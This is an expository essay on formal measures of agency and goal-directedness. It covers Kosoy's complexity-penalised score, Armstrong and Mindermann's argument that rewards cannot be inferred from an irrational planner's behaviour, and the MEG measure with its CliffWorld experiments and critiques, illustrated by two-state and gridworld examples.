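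If we add "keep staying" and "keep moving" to the list of goals with equal weights, each of the four policies has a 74 per cent probability of being an agent. If we also give half the device weight to devices that ignore their state, "go to A" and "go to B" return to 85 per cent, while the other two fall to 46 per cent. The result depends on both the goals and how simple a mechanical explanation the observer can think of. A marble in a bowl still gets 85 per cent, because neither list of devices includes one that rolls downhill.

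In the calculation for "go to A", the goal B explains the system's actions exactly as well as the goal A does. This is because ε can be 1, and with only two actions, a system that always fails to pursue B behaves just like one that always succeeds in pursuing A. In the gridworld, a system that always errs has three wrong moves to choose from, so consistent failure is a worse explanation there.

### Kosoy's definition

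Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed a score that doesn't need a list of devices. Given a utility function U, it asks how rarely a random policy π′ does at least as well as the observed policy π:

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)].

If one random policy in eight does as well, the gain g is 3 bits. Kosoy then subtracts the complexity of the utility function and takes the best result over all utility functions:

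agency of π = max over U of [g(π | U) − K(U)].

A more general version also searches over the beliefs the system might have about its environment and penalizes their complexity. When the environment is known, only the utility function is left to search over and penalize.

Trivial rewards, disguised or not, gain nothing under this definition, because every random policy does as well as the observed one. When several equivalent rewards have different numbers of non-zero entries, the one with the shortest description gives the maximum.

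The score is closely related to the coherence ratio. Xu and Rivera describe their measure as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's, and mention that one could draw rewards from a distribution that favours simple ones. If each reward has probability 2^−K, then a reward for which the policy is optimal contributes 2^−K to the ratio, multiplied by the number of policies and divided by the number tied for best. The base-2 logarithm of that contribution is g − K. The coherence ratio adds up the contributions of all such rewards, while Kosoy's score depends only on the reward that best explains the policy.

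### Counting the bits

Suppose that random policies are drawn uniformly. A random draw can always pick the observed policy itself, so the chance of doing at least as well as that policy is at least one divided by the number of policies. The gain therefore can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies. This limit is 2 bits in the two-state environment. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ policies, so the limit is 20 bits.

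An arbitrary policy in the larger environment is the only optimal policy for a reward designed specifically for it, so the gain is the full 20 bits. But the description of that reward must specify one of four actions in each of ten states, which takes 2 bits per state, or 20 bits, and must also include the instruction to reward those actions. Subtracting this description length from the gain leaves a score slightly below zero.

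A counting argument shows that most policies would still score low with any other choice of rewards. If a utility function takes k bits to describe, a policy can score s bits with it only if at most one random policy in 2^(k + s) does as well, so at most a fraction 2^−(k + s) of all policies can qualify. Adding these fractions over all utility functions gives at most 2^−s, because the weights 2^−k add up to at most 1. So at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 policies can score 10 bits or more, whatever language we use to describe the utility functions. By contrast, most random policies in such environments pass the final-state test.

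In the two-state environment, suppose the system is equally likely to start in A or B and γ = ½. The table shows the gain, in bits, for several simple rewards before subtracting the penalty for complexity.

| What the reward pays for | stay everywhere | always move | go to A | go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| being in A | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2 | 0 |
| being in B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 2 |
| staying | 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
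| moving | 0 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Go to A" gains 2 bits from a reward for being in A, because only one policy in four does as well. "Stay everywhere" gains only 0.42 bits from that reward, because three policies in four do at least as well, but it gains 2 bits from a reward for staying. Every policy gains the maximum of 2 bits from some reward, so the scores depend entirely on how many bits it takes to describe each reward.

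### Where the charge goes wrong

A policy can gain at most 2 bits here, so the choice of language determines which policy, if any, scores above zero. Suppose the one-bit program "0" means a reward for being in A. "Go to A" then scores 1 bit. Another policy would need a second one-bit program to score above zero, and that would leave no room for any other programs. In a language where "0" means a reward for staying, "stay everywhere" is the only policy that scores above zero. "Go to A" and "go to B" are mirror images, but they can't both score above zero in any language that can describe all reward functions. In an ordinary programming language, even the shortest program for a reward would probably take more than 2 bits, so all four scores would be negative.

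The choice of language matters less in larger environments, because translating between two languages takes the same number of bits however many states there are, while the possible gain grows. In the Taxi game, with 500 states and six actions, the possible gain is about 1,292 bits.

But in larger environments a passive policy can get a very high score. Suppose each of the ten states has exactly one self-loop. The rule "reward staying" makes "stay everywhere" the only optimal policy, which gains the full 20 bits. The rule "reward being in state 7" has to include the state's number, which takes about 3.3 bits. And if two of the four actions are equally quick ways to reach state 7 from each of the other nine states, 2⁹ policies are optimal and the gain is only 11 bits. A policy that never moves would then score higher than one that always reaches state 7.

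This happens because "reward staying" is tailored to the policy. Such a reward takes about as many bits to describe as the policy does, so its description is short whenever the policy is simple. A reader of Kosoy's work raised a related objection about people. If a person takes more actions than there are bits in a description of their brain, the best utility function might be "do exactly what this brain would do". For example, if a 1,000-bit program makes 2,000 choices between two options, a reward for copying the program gains 2,000 bits and loses little more than 1,000 for the length of its description.

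Kosoy also considers drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. A policy that takes k bits to describe then has a probability of about 2^−k, so its gain is at most about k bits. "Stay everywhere" can no longer score highly, and copying the 1,000-bit program gains no more bits than are subtracted for complexity. However, in a known environment, the system that goes to state 7 also loses its score, because its policy can be described as "whatever is optimal for a reward in state 7", which is barely longer than the description of the reward.

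Orseau and colleagues face the same difficulty. If devices can be any program, one of them can compute what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. They suggest penalizing devices for computing time. But if agents can still plan without a penalty, everything may start to look like an agent, so they propose doubling the penalty for describing a goal.

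Kosoy's practical version measures the complexity of both policies and utility functions as the length of the program plus the logarithms of the time and memory it needs. A policy then scores highly if its goal is easy to state but any policy that does as well is hard to compute. This fits the Go example, but no policy in the two-state environment can score highly, because finding the best one takes almost no computation. When a reader objected that a short program that searches for good actions might score low, Kosoy agreed that the version without the time and memory terms was only a toy model.

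A high score also doesn't identify a single goal. The policy "go to A" gains 2 bits under a reward for being in A, a reward for staying in A, or a penalty for being in B. These three get the same score if their descriptions are equally long. Kosoy makes the probability of a utility function proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length of its description, divided by the probability that a random policy does as well. Rewards with the same gain can then differ in probability only through the length of their descriptions, which depends on the language used.

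### Separating a planner from its reward

These scores assume that a system is reasonably good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They divide a policy into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the system's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and any reward function fits it, because there is always a planner that turns that reward function into the observed policy. Watching the system in more environments may not help, because the planner may be just as irrational there.

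One would hope that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, would exclude strange combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. For any policy, they construct three "degenerate" explanations:

- a planner that produces this policy for every reward, together with a reward of zero;
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for obeying the policy and 0 for disobeying it;
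- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward.

In a reasonable language, all three degenerate explanations take at most a few bits more than the simplest explanation. Given any planner and reward that fit the policy, a short program can apply the planner to the reward to obtain the policy. Another short program can then build each degenerate explanation from the policy.

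"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that one can reverse both the reward and the planner's use of it without adding much complexity. The policy "go to A" could come from a competent system that wants to be in A, from a system that wants to be in B and always does the worst thing for its goal, or from a system that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. These explanations are about equally simple, so choosing the simplest one can't settle whether the system has a goal.

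Armstrong and Mindermann think the situation is worse for human beings. They conjecture that a sensible account of someone's goals and biases is much more complex than the degenerate explanations. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the reason the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person can give different answers at different times. This part of the argument is informal because a precise definition of a sensible account would already solve most of the problem.

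Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy rejects the stronger conclusion that behaviour can't reveal a system's goals. Her definition excludes the degenerate explanations because it doesn't let the observer choose a planner freely. The zero reward has no gain. Under the reversed reward, the observed policy is the worst possible, so every random policy does at least as well and the gain is also zero. For a reward for obeying the policy, the complexity penalty roughly cancels the gain.

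A commenter on Kosoy's proposal objected that any policy can be rewritten as maximising a reward with very little added complexity. Kosoy replied that the reward must be much simpler than the policy, which rules out any reward that copies the policy.

Her reply requires a system to do well by its own goal, which is an assumption about its planner, so it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The assumption is fairly weak, since the system only has to do better than most random policies. It suits a Go program but can mislead us about a person who fails systematically. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that a person wanted to fail. If a system stays in B because it wrongly believes that the door to A is locked, a test that uses only the real environment will not detect its wish to be in A. Kosoy's more general version could include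 the false belief, but would penalise the added complexity.

When another commenter raised the problem of utility functions that share an optimal policy, Kosoy replied that her aim was to find behaviour that serves the unknown utility function, which doesn't always require identifying it. She also conjectured that, if the system's beliefs are known, a perfectly optimal system has essentially only one utility function. She later accepted the conjecture was false as stated, because one can change the value of whatever would follow an action the system never takes. She hopes a modified version will hold for highly agentic systems, though she thinks there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock.

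## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Penalizing complex rewards requires a language in which to describe them, and the choice of language can decide the outcome. One can avoid that choice by fixing in advance which features of the world a goal may concern, then checking how well the best goal of that kind predicts the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), building on Dennett's proposal to judge goals by how useful they are.

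To work out what behaviour a goal predicts, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible for a given utility function. They include levels below the optimum because a single mistake would refute a goal that predicted only optimal behaviour. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the policy never varies. Choosing this policy assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it achieves the goal.

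### A mouse and a piece of cheese

Their first example is a mouse with a piece of cheese on its left or its right, each with probability ½. The mouse can see where the cheese is and makes one move. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. With only one decision, the most random policies are the Boltzmann-rational ones, which go towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

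The number β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. The mouse moves at random when β = 0, almost always gets the cheese when β is high, and almost always avoids it when β is very negative.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction then has β = ln 2 and gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting by coin toss would give ln ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, a perfect prediction is possible, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or ln 2.

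For any number of decisions, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (ln π_β(action | state) − ln(1/|A|)) ].

The sum is over the decisions, π_β is the most random policy for a given β, and |A| is the number of actions. E_π is the average over the histories that π itself produces. If the goal is unknown, the measure is the highest score over all permitted utility functions.

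A uniformly random policy scores 0 for every goal. A policy that is the only optimal one for some permitted goal gets the maximum score, ln |A| per decision. If all policies do equally well under a utility function, the most random policy that does that well is the uniform one. Trivial rewards like this therefore add nothing to the score, even when potential shaping makes them look nontrivial.

Adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by any number except zero doesn't change the score, because β adjusts. With β fixed at 1, the average logarithm for the mouse that always finds the cheese would be −0.13, and doubling the utility would raise it to −0.018 even though the mouse behaves the same way. Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know how likely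 a policy's performance is to be an accident. They mention that the score could be given a minus sign whenever the policy does worse than chance. Without that sign, the score can't distinguish wanting cheese from avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same reversal.

### What a goal may be about

In the two-state environment, the system starts in A or B with probability ½ each and makes one decision. The scores depend on which variables the utility function can use.

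| Goals may concern | stay everywhere | always move | go to A | go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start state only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the next state | 0 | 0 | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| whether the state changed | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the start state and the next state | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 |

The first row is all zeros because the system can't affect where it starts. In the second row, the most random policy for any level of success goes to A with the same probability q from both states. Setting q = 1 predicts "go to A" perfectly. "Stay everywhere" ends in A and B half the time each, so the best prediction is q = ½, which is no better than chance. In the third row, the results for these two policies are swapped. In the last row, a utility function can assign a value to every combination of start and destination, so each policy is the only optimal one for some goal.

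The second row isn't always the sensible choice, as the mouse example shows. A mouse that always finds the cheese goes left half the time and right half the time, so it would score 0 if its goals could concern only the square where it ends up. It scores ln 2 because the permitted variable is whether it gets the cheese, which depends on the cheese's position as well as the mouse's. "Stay everywhere" works the same way, except that the variable is whether it ended where it started.

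MacDermott and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation. With a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. To avoid this, they leave the actions out of the permitted variables. The last row of the table shows that this is not always enough, since in a deterministic environment the start and the destination together can reveal the action. Leaving out too many variables can also hide a goal. A system that follows instructions looks aimless unless its goals can refer to the instruction, and a system may be pursuing something nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence a set of variables provides, and a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal.

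With several decisions, the score also depends on when the system receives utility. Suppose it makes n decisions. If being in A gives utility after each one, "go to A" scores n × ln 2. If only the final state gives utility, "go to A" scores ln 2, because the earlier moves don't affect utility and the most random policy chooses them by coin toss. "Stay everywhere" and "always move" score 0 in both cases because they fail the test of final-state coherence.

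*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a decision can affect a later variable T only through an earlier one, S, then the score for goals about S is at least as high as the score for goals about T. This is because any utility function over T has an equivalent over S, which gives each value of S the average utility it leads to. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a system directed towards next week's state must also appear directed towards tomorrow's, so an observer doesn't have to wait until next week. But a high score for near goals doesn't imply a high score for distant ones. When "go to A" is used for the first of two decisions, it scores ln 2 for goals about the next state but 0 for goals about the final one, because the second decision can correct the first.

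### The CliffWorld experiments

To compute the score in an MDP, one works backwards from the last decision, as in ordinary backward induction, but replaces the maximum over actions with a smoothed version:

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s, action)).

Here Q is the value of taking an action and then continuing with the same soft policy. The algorithm starts with a guess for β and compares the expected utility of the soft policy with that of the observed policy. It raises β if the observed policy does better and lowers β if the observed policy does worse. For a known utility function, predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so this procedure approaches the right answer. If the goal is unknown, a neural network assigns a utility to each state, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. That search can end at a lower peak, so its result is only a lower bound. Both versions require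 trying other policies in the environment, which recordings of past behaviour don't allow.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the system one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is 10 at the goal, -10 on cliff squares and -1 on all other squares.

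In the first experiment, the system took a random action with probability ε and an optimal one otherwise.

| ε | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the policy becomes more random, as they should, but the first column starts surprisingly low. In the second experiment, a fully optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 for the true reward. If the settings were otherwise the same, making a tenth of the actions random cuts that score by over nine tenths, but cuts the score for the best goal found by only about a quarter.

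A likely reason is that a soft policy makes a mistake less often when more reward is at stake, while random actions are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two actions, with a stake of 1 in half of the choices and 10 in the other half, and chooses wrongly one time in ten in both halves. The best soft policy for the true stakes scores about 0.23 per decision. A utility function with equal stakes scores 0.37, because its soft policy makes errors equally often in both halves, as the system does. A search for an unknown goal can therefore find a utility function that fits the errors better than the true one. Even a system that is clearly trying to reach the goal may get a low score for the true reward because its mistakes are unlike those of a soft policy.

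The second experiment used optimal policies but widened the goal from one square to four, along the top row and down the last column.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the true reward scores lower because the task is easier. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The score rises slightly from three squares to four, so the decline isn't steady. In the first row, the best goal found scores lower than the true reward. The network could presumably represent something very close to that reward, so the search must have missed a better goal.

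With a wider goal region, the second column stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares. That policy is also optimal for a narrower reward given only on those squares, and fewer policies do well under the narrower reward. The same happens in a single choice among four rooms if the system always goes to room 1. If the goal is to be in room 1 or room 2, the best prediction splits its probability between the two and scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. If the goal is to be in room 1, the score is ln 4 = 1.39. Taking the maximum therefore favours the narrowest goal that fits, even when the system's actual reward is broader. If someone locked room 1, a system with the broader goal would go to room 2, but we would have no reason to predict that from the narrow goal.

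### Dependence on the states a system visits

The average in the formula covers only histories that the system produces, so the same policy can get different scores. Suppose the two-state system starts in A with probability p, and goals can be about the next state. "Go to A" scores 0.69 for every p. "Stay everywhere" and "always move" both score 0 when p = ½, 0.37 when p = 0.9 and 0.69 when p = 1.

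In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) discusses a case like the last one. A lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Dennett rejects this description because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match. MEG compares a goal's predictions only with chance, so a lectern that never leaves its place gets the maximum score. The score drops to 0 if someone keeps moving the lectern between two places and it stays wherever it is put.

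MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in how they act in the start state may spend all their time in different regions and get very different scores. They suggest testing systems under deliberate changes to the environment, which could distinguish a true goal from one that merely coincides with it in familiar conditions. Even with such tests, observed behaviour supports only limited predictions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an observer can infer about an agent's behaviour in new environments, assuming that the agent acts on a model of the world.

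Moving the system around doesn't rule out a marble in a bowl as goal-directed, since the marble scores ln 2 on MEG. MEG doesn't compare the goal with a mechanical explanation, as the test by Orseau and colleagues does.

### Looking inside as well

MacDermott and colleagues think that an account of a system's internal workings might show which variables its goals concern and hold up better in new conditions, but they consider behavioural measures more practical for now. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in fully visible grids.

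In one variant tested by Arghal and colleagues, the grid contained a key but no door. The key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. A score that allowed only goals about the target square would leave out the key and so count these moves as noise.

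They then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly and, on average, placed the goal within two steps of its true position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction matches the model's beliefs about the grid, many of its errors came from false beliefs. A purely behavioural test would count those errors as evidence that the model has no goal, as it would for the system that wrongly believes the door to A is locked.

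But this figure is hard to interpret on its own. Often two of the four directions lead towards the goal, so even a map with random errors would make many wrong moves look correct. Overall, the model's moves also agreed slightly less with the reconstructed grids than with the real ones. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's choices only by altering activations in all layers at once. Changing single layers near where they had read out the map had no effect. They therefore found information about the goal inside the model, but did not show that this information drives its moves.

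### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard object to classifiers that read a network's internals, and they also argue that behavioural measures can't be objective, with MEG as their main example. They begin with cases where acting at random is as good as acting optimally. A mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, a stone "craves" cheese but can't move, and a mouse "collects" black holes where every path leads into one. They worry that such systems count as goal-directed towards anything they can't influence.

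This is a serious problem for a test that checks only whether a policy is optimal for some reward, but MEG handles all three cases. In each, every available policy has the same expected utility, so the most random one is uniform and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard partly anticipate this answer. They reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but a system's behaviour shouldn't be evidence that it wants an outcome it can't affect. They also doubt that the answer covers the black hole, because the mouse's choices lead to different intermediate states. If goals can be about the route, the score can be positive, but it then measures a preference for a route.

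Their objection about the precision of goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want to eat now or secure the cheese for later. Two goals that predict the same actions in every observed situation get the same score. An experimenter can separate some of them by swapping the cheese for another kind, but a finer distinction always remains to be tested. This is another example of the partial identifiability of rewards, but it does not affect the degree of goal-directedness, because the mouse scores 0.69 whether we call its goal "cheese" or "this cheese".

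In another example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each observes the other's decision while making its own. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which MEG's framework doesn't allow, and methods from game theory soon require too much computation. If each mouse instead reacts to the other's previous move, the loop disappears, and we can treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment. But this works only if the second mouse keeps to a fixed policy. To score the first mouse, we need to know how well other policies would have done, and a second mouse that learns or bluffs would have responded differently to those policies. The example shows that MEG can be impractical or misleading among several adaptive agents, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about their goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence.

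As an alternative, they propose placing systems in realistic simulations with other agents and recording features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without assuming any inner goals. This would supply the varied situations that MEG lacks when a system always visits the same states. But calling a system persistent requires saying what it persists in, which again means choosing variables. They acknowledge that simulations can go out of date as people use AI systems in new ways. They also accept that existing measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings.

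The table for the two-state environment shows that choosing a different variable turns the highest scores into the lowest, which supports the broader claim that scores depend on the modelling framework. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a related objection to Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

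Dennett answered this charge in 1981. He argues that we can choose whether to treat something as a rational agent, but that whether the resulting predictions succeed is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they don't see that many other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. If two rival interpretations work equally well, that is also a fact about the system. Likewise, once an observer has fixed the variables, the environment and the starting conditions for MEG, the policy determines the score. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the system alone doesn't determine a single score, but it doesn't follow that an observer can get any score they like.

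The observer still needs a reason to prefer one set of variables. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might select frames by their predictive power. This would fail if applied directly to MEG, because adding variables adds utility functions and can never lower the maximum. The most permissive frame would always score highest, and in that frame all deterministic policies tie. Predictions about new situations are a better guide. Suppose we have seen a system only in A, where it stays. If goals may concern both the start and the next state, some goals that fit this behaviour perfectly would lead the system to stay in B and others would lead it to move, so we can't predict what it will do there. If goals may concern only the next state, or only whether the state changes, we get a definite prediction in each case, which we can test by pushing the system into B. If the system then stays in B,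 the observer must still judge whether staying put counts as a goal.

Dennett expects fewer interpretations to fit richer systems. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the device can also detect people shivering, look up the weather, buy fuel and check the insulation, it becomes much harder to find another job it would do equally well. He thinks that eventually only one interpretation remains in practice, although others are always possible in principle. The two-state environment has too few situations and actions for this to happen.
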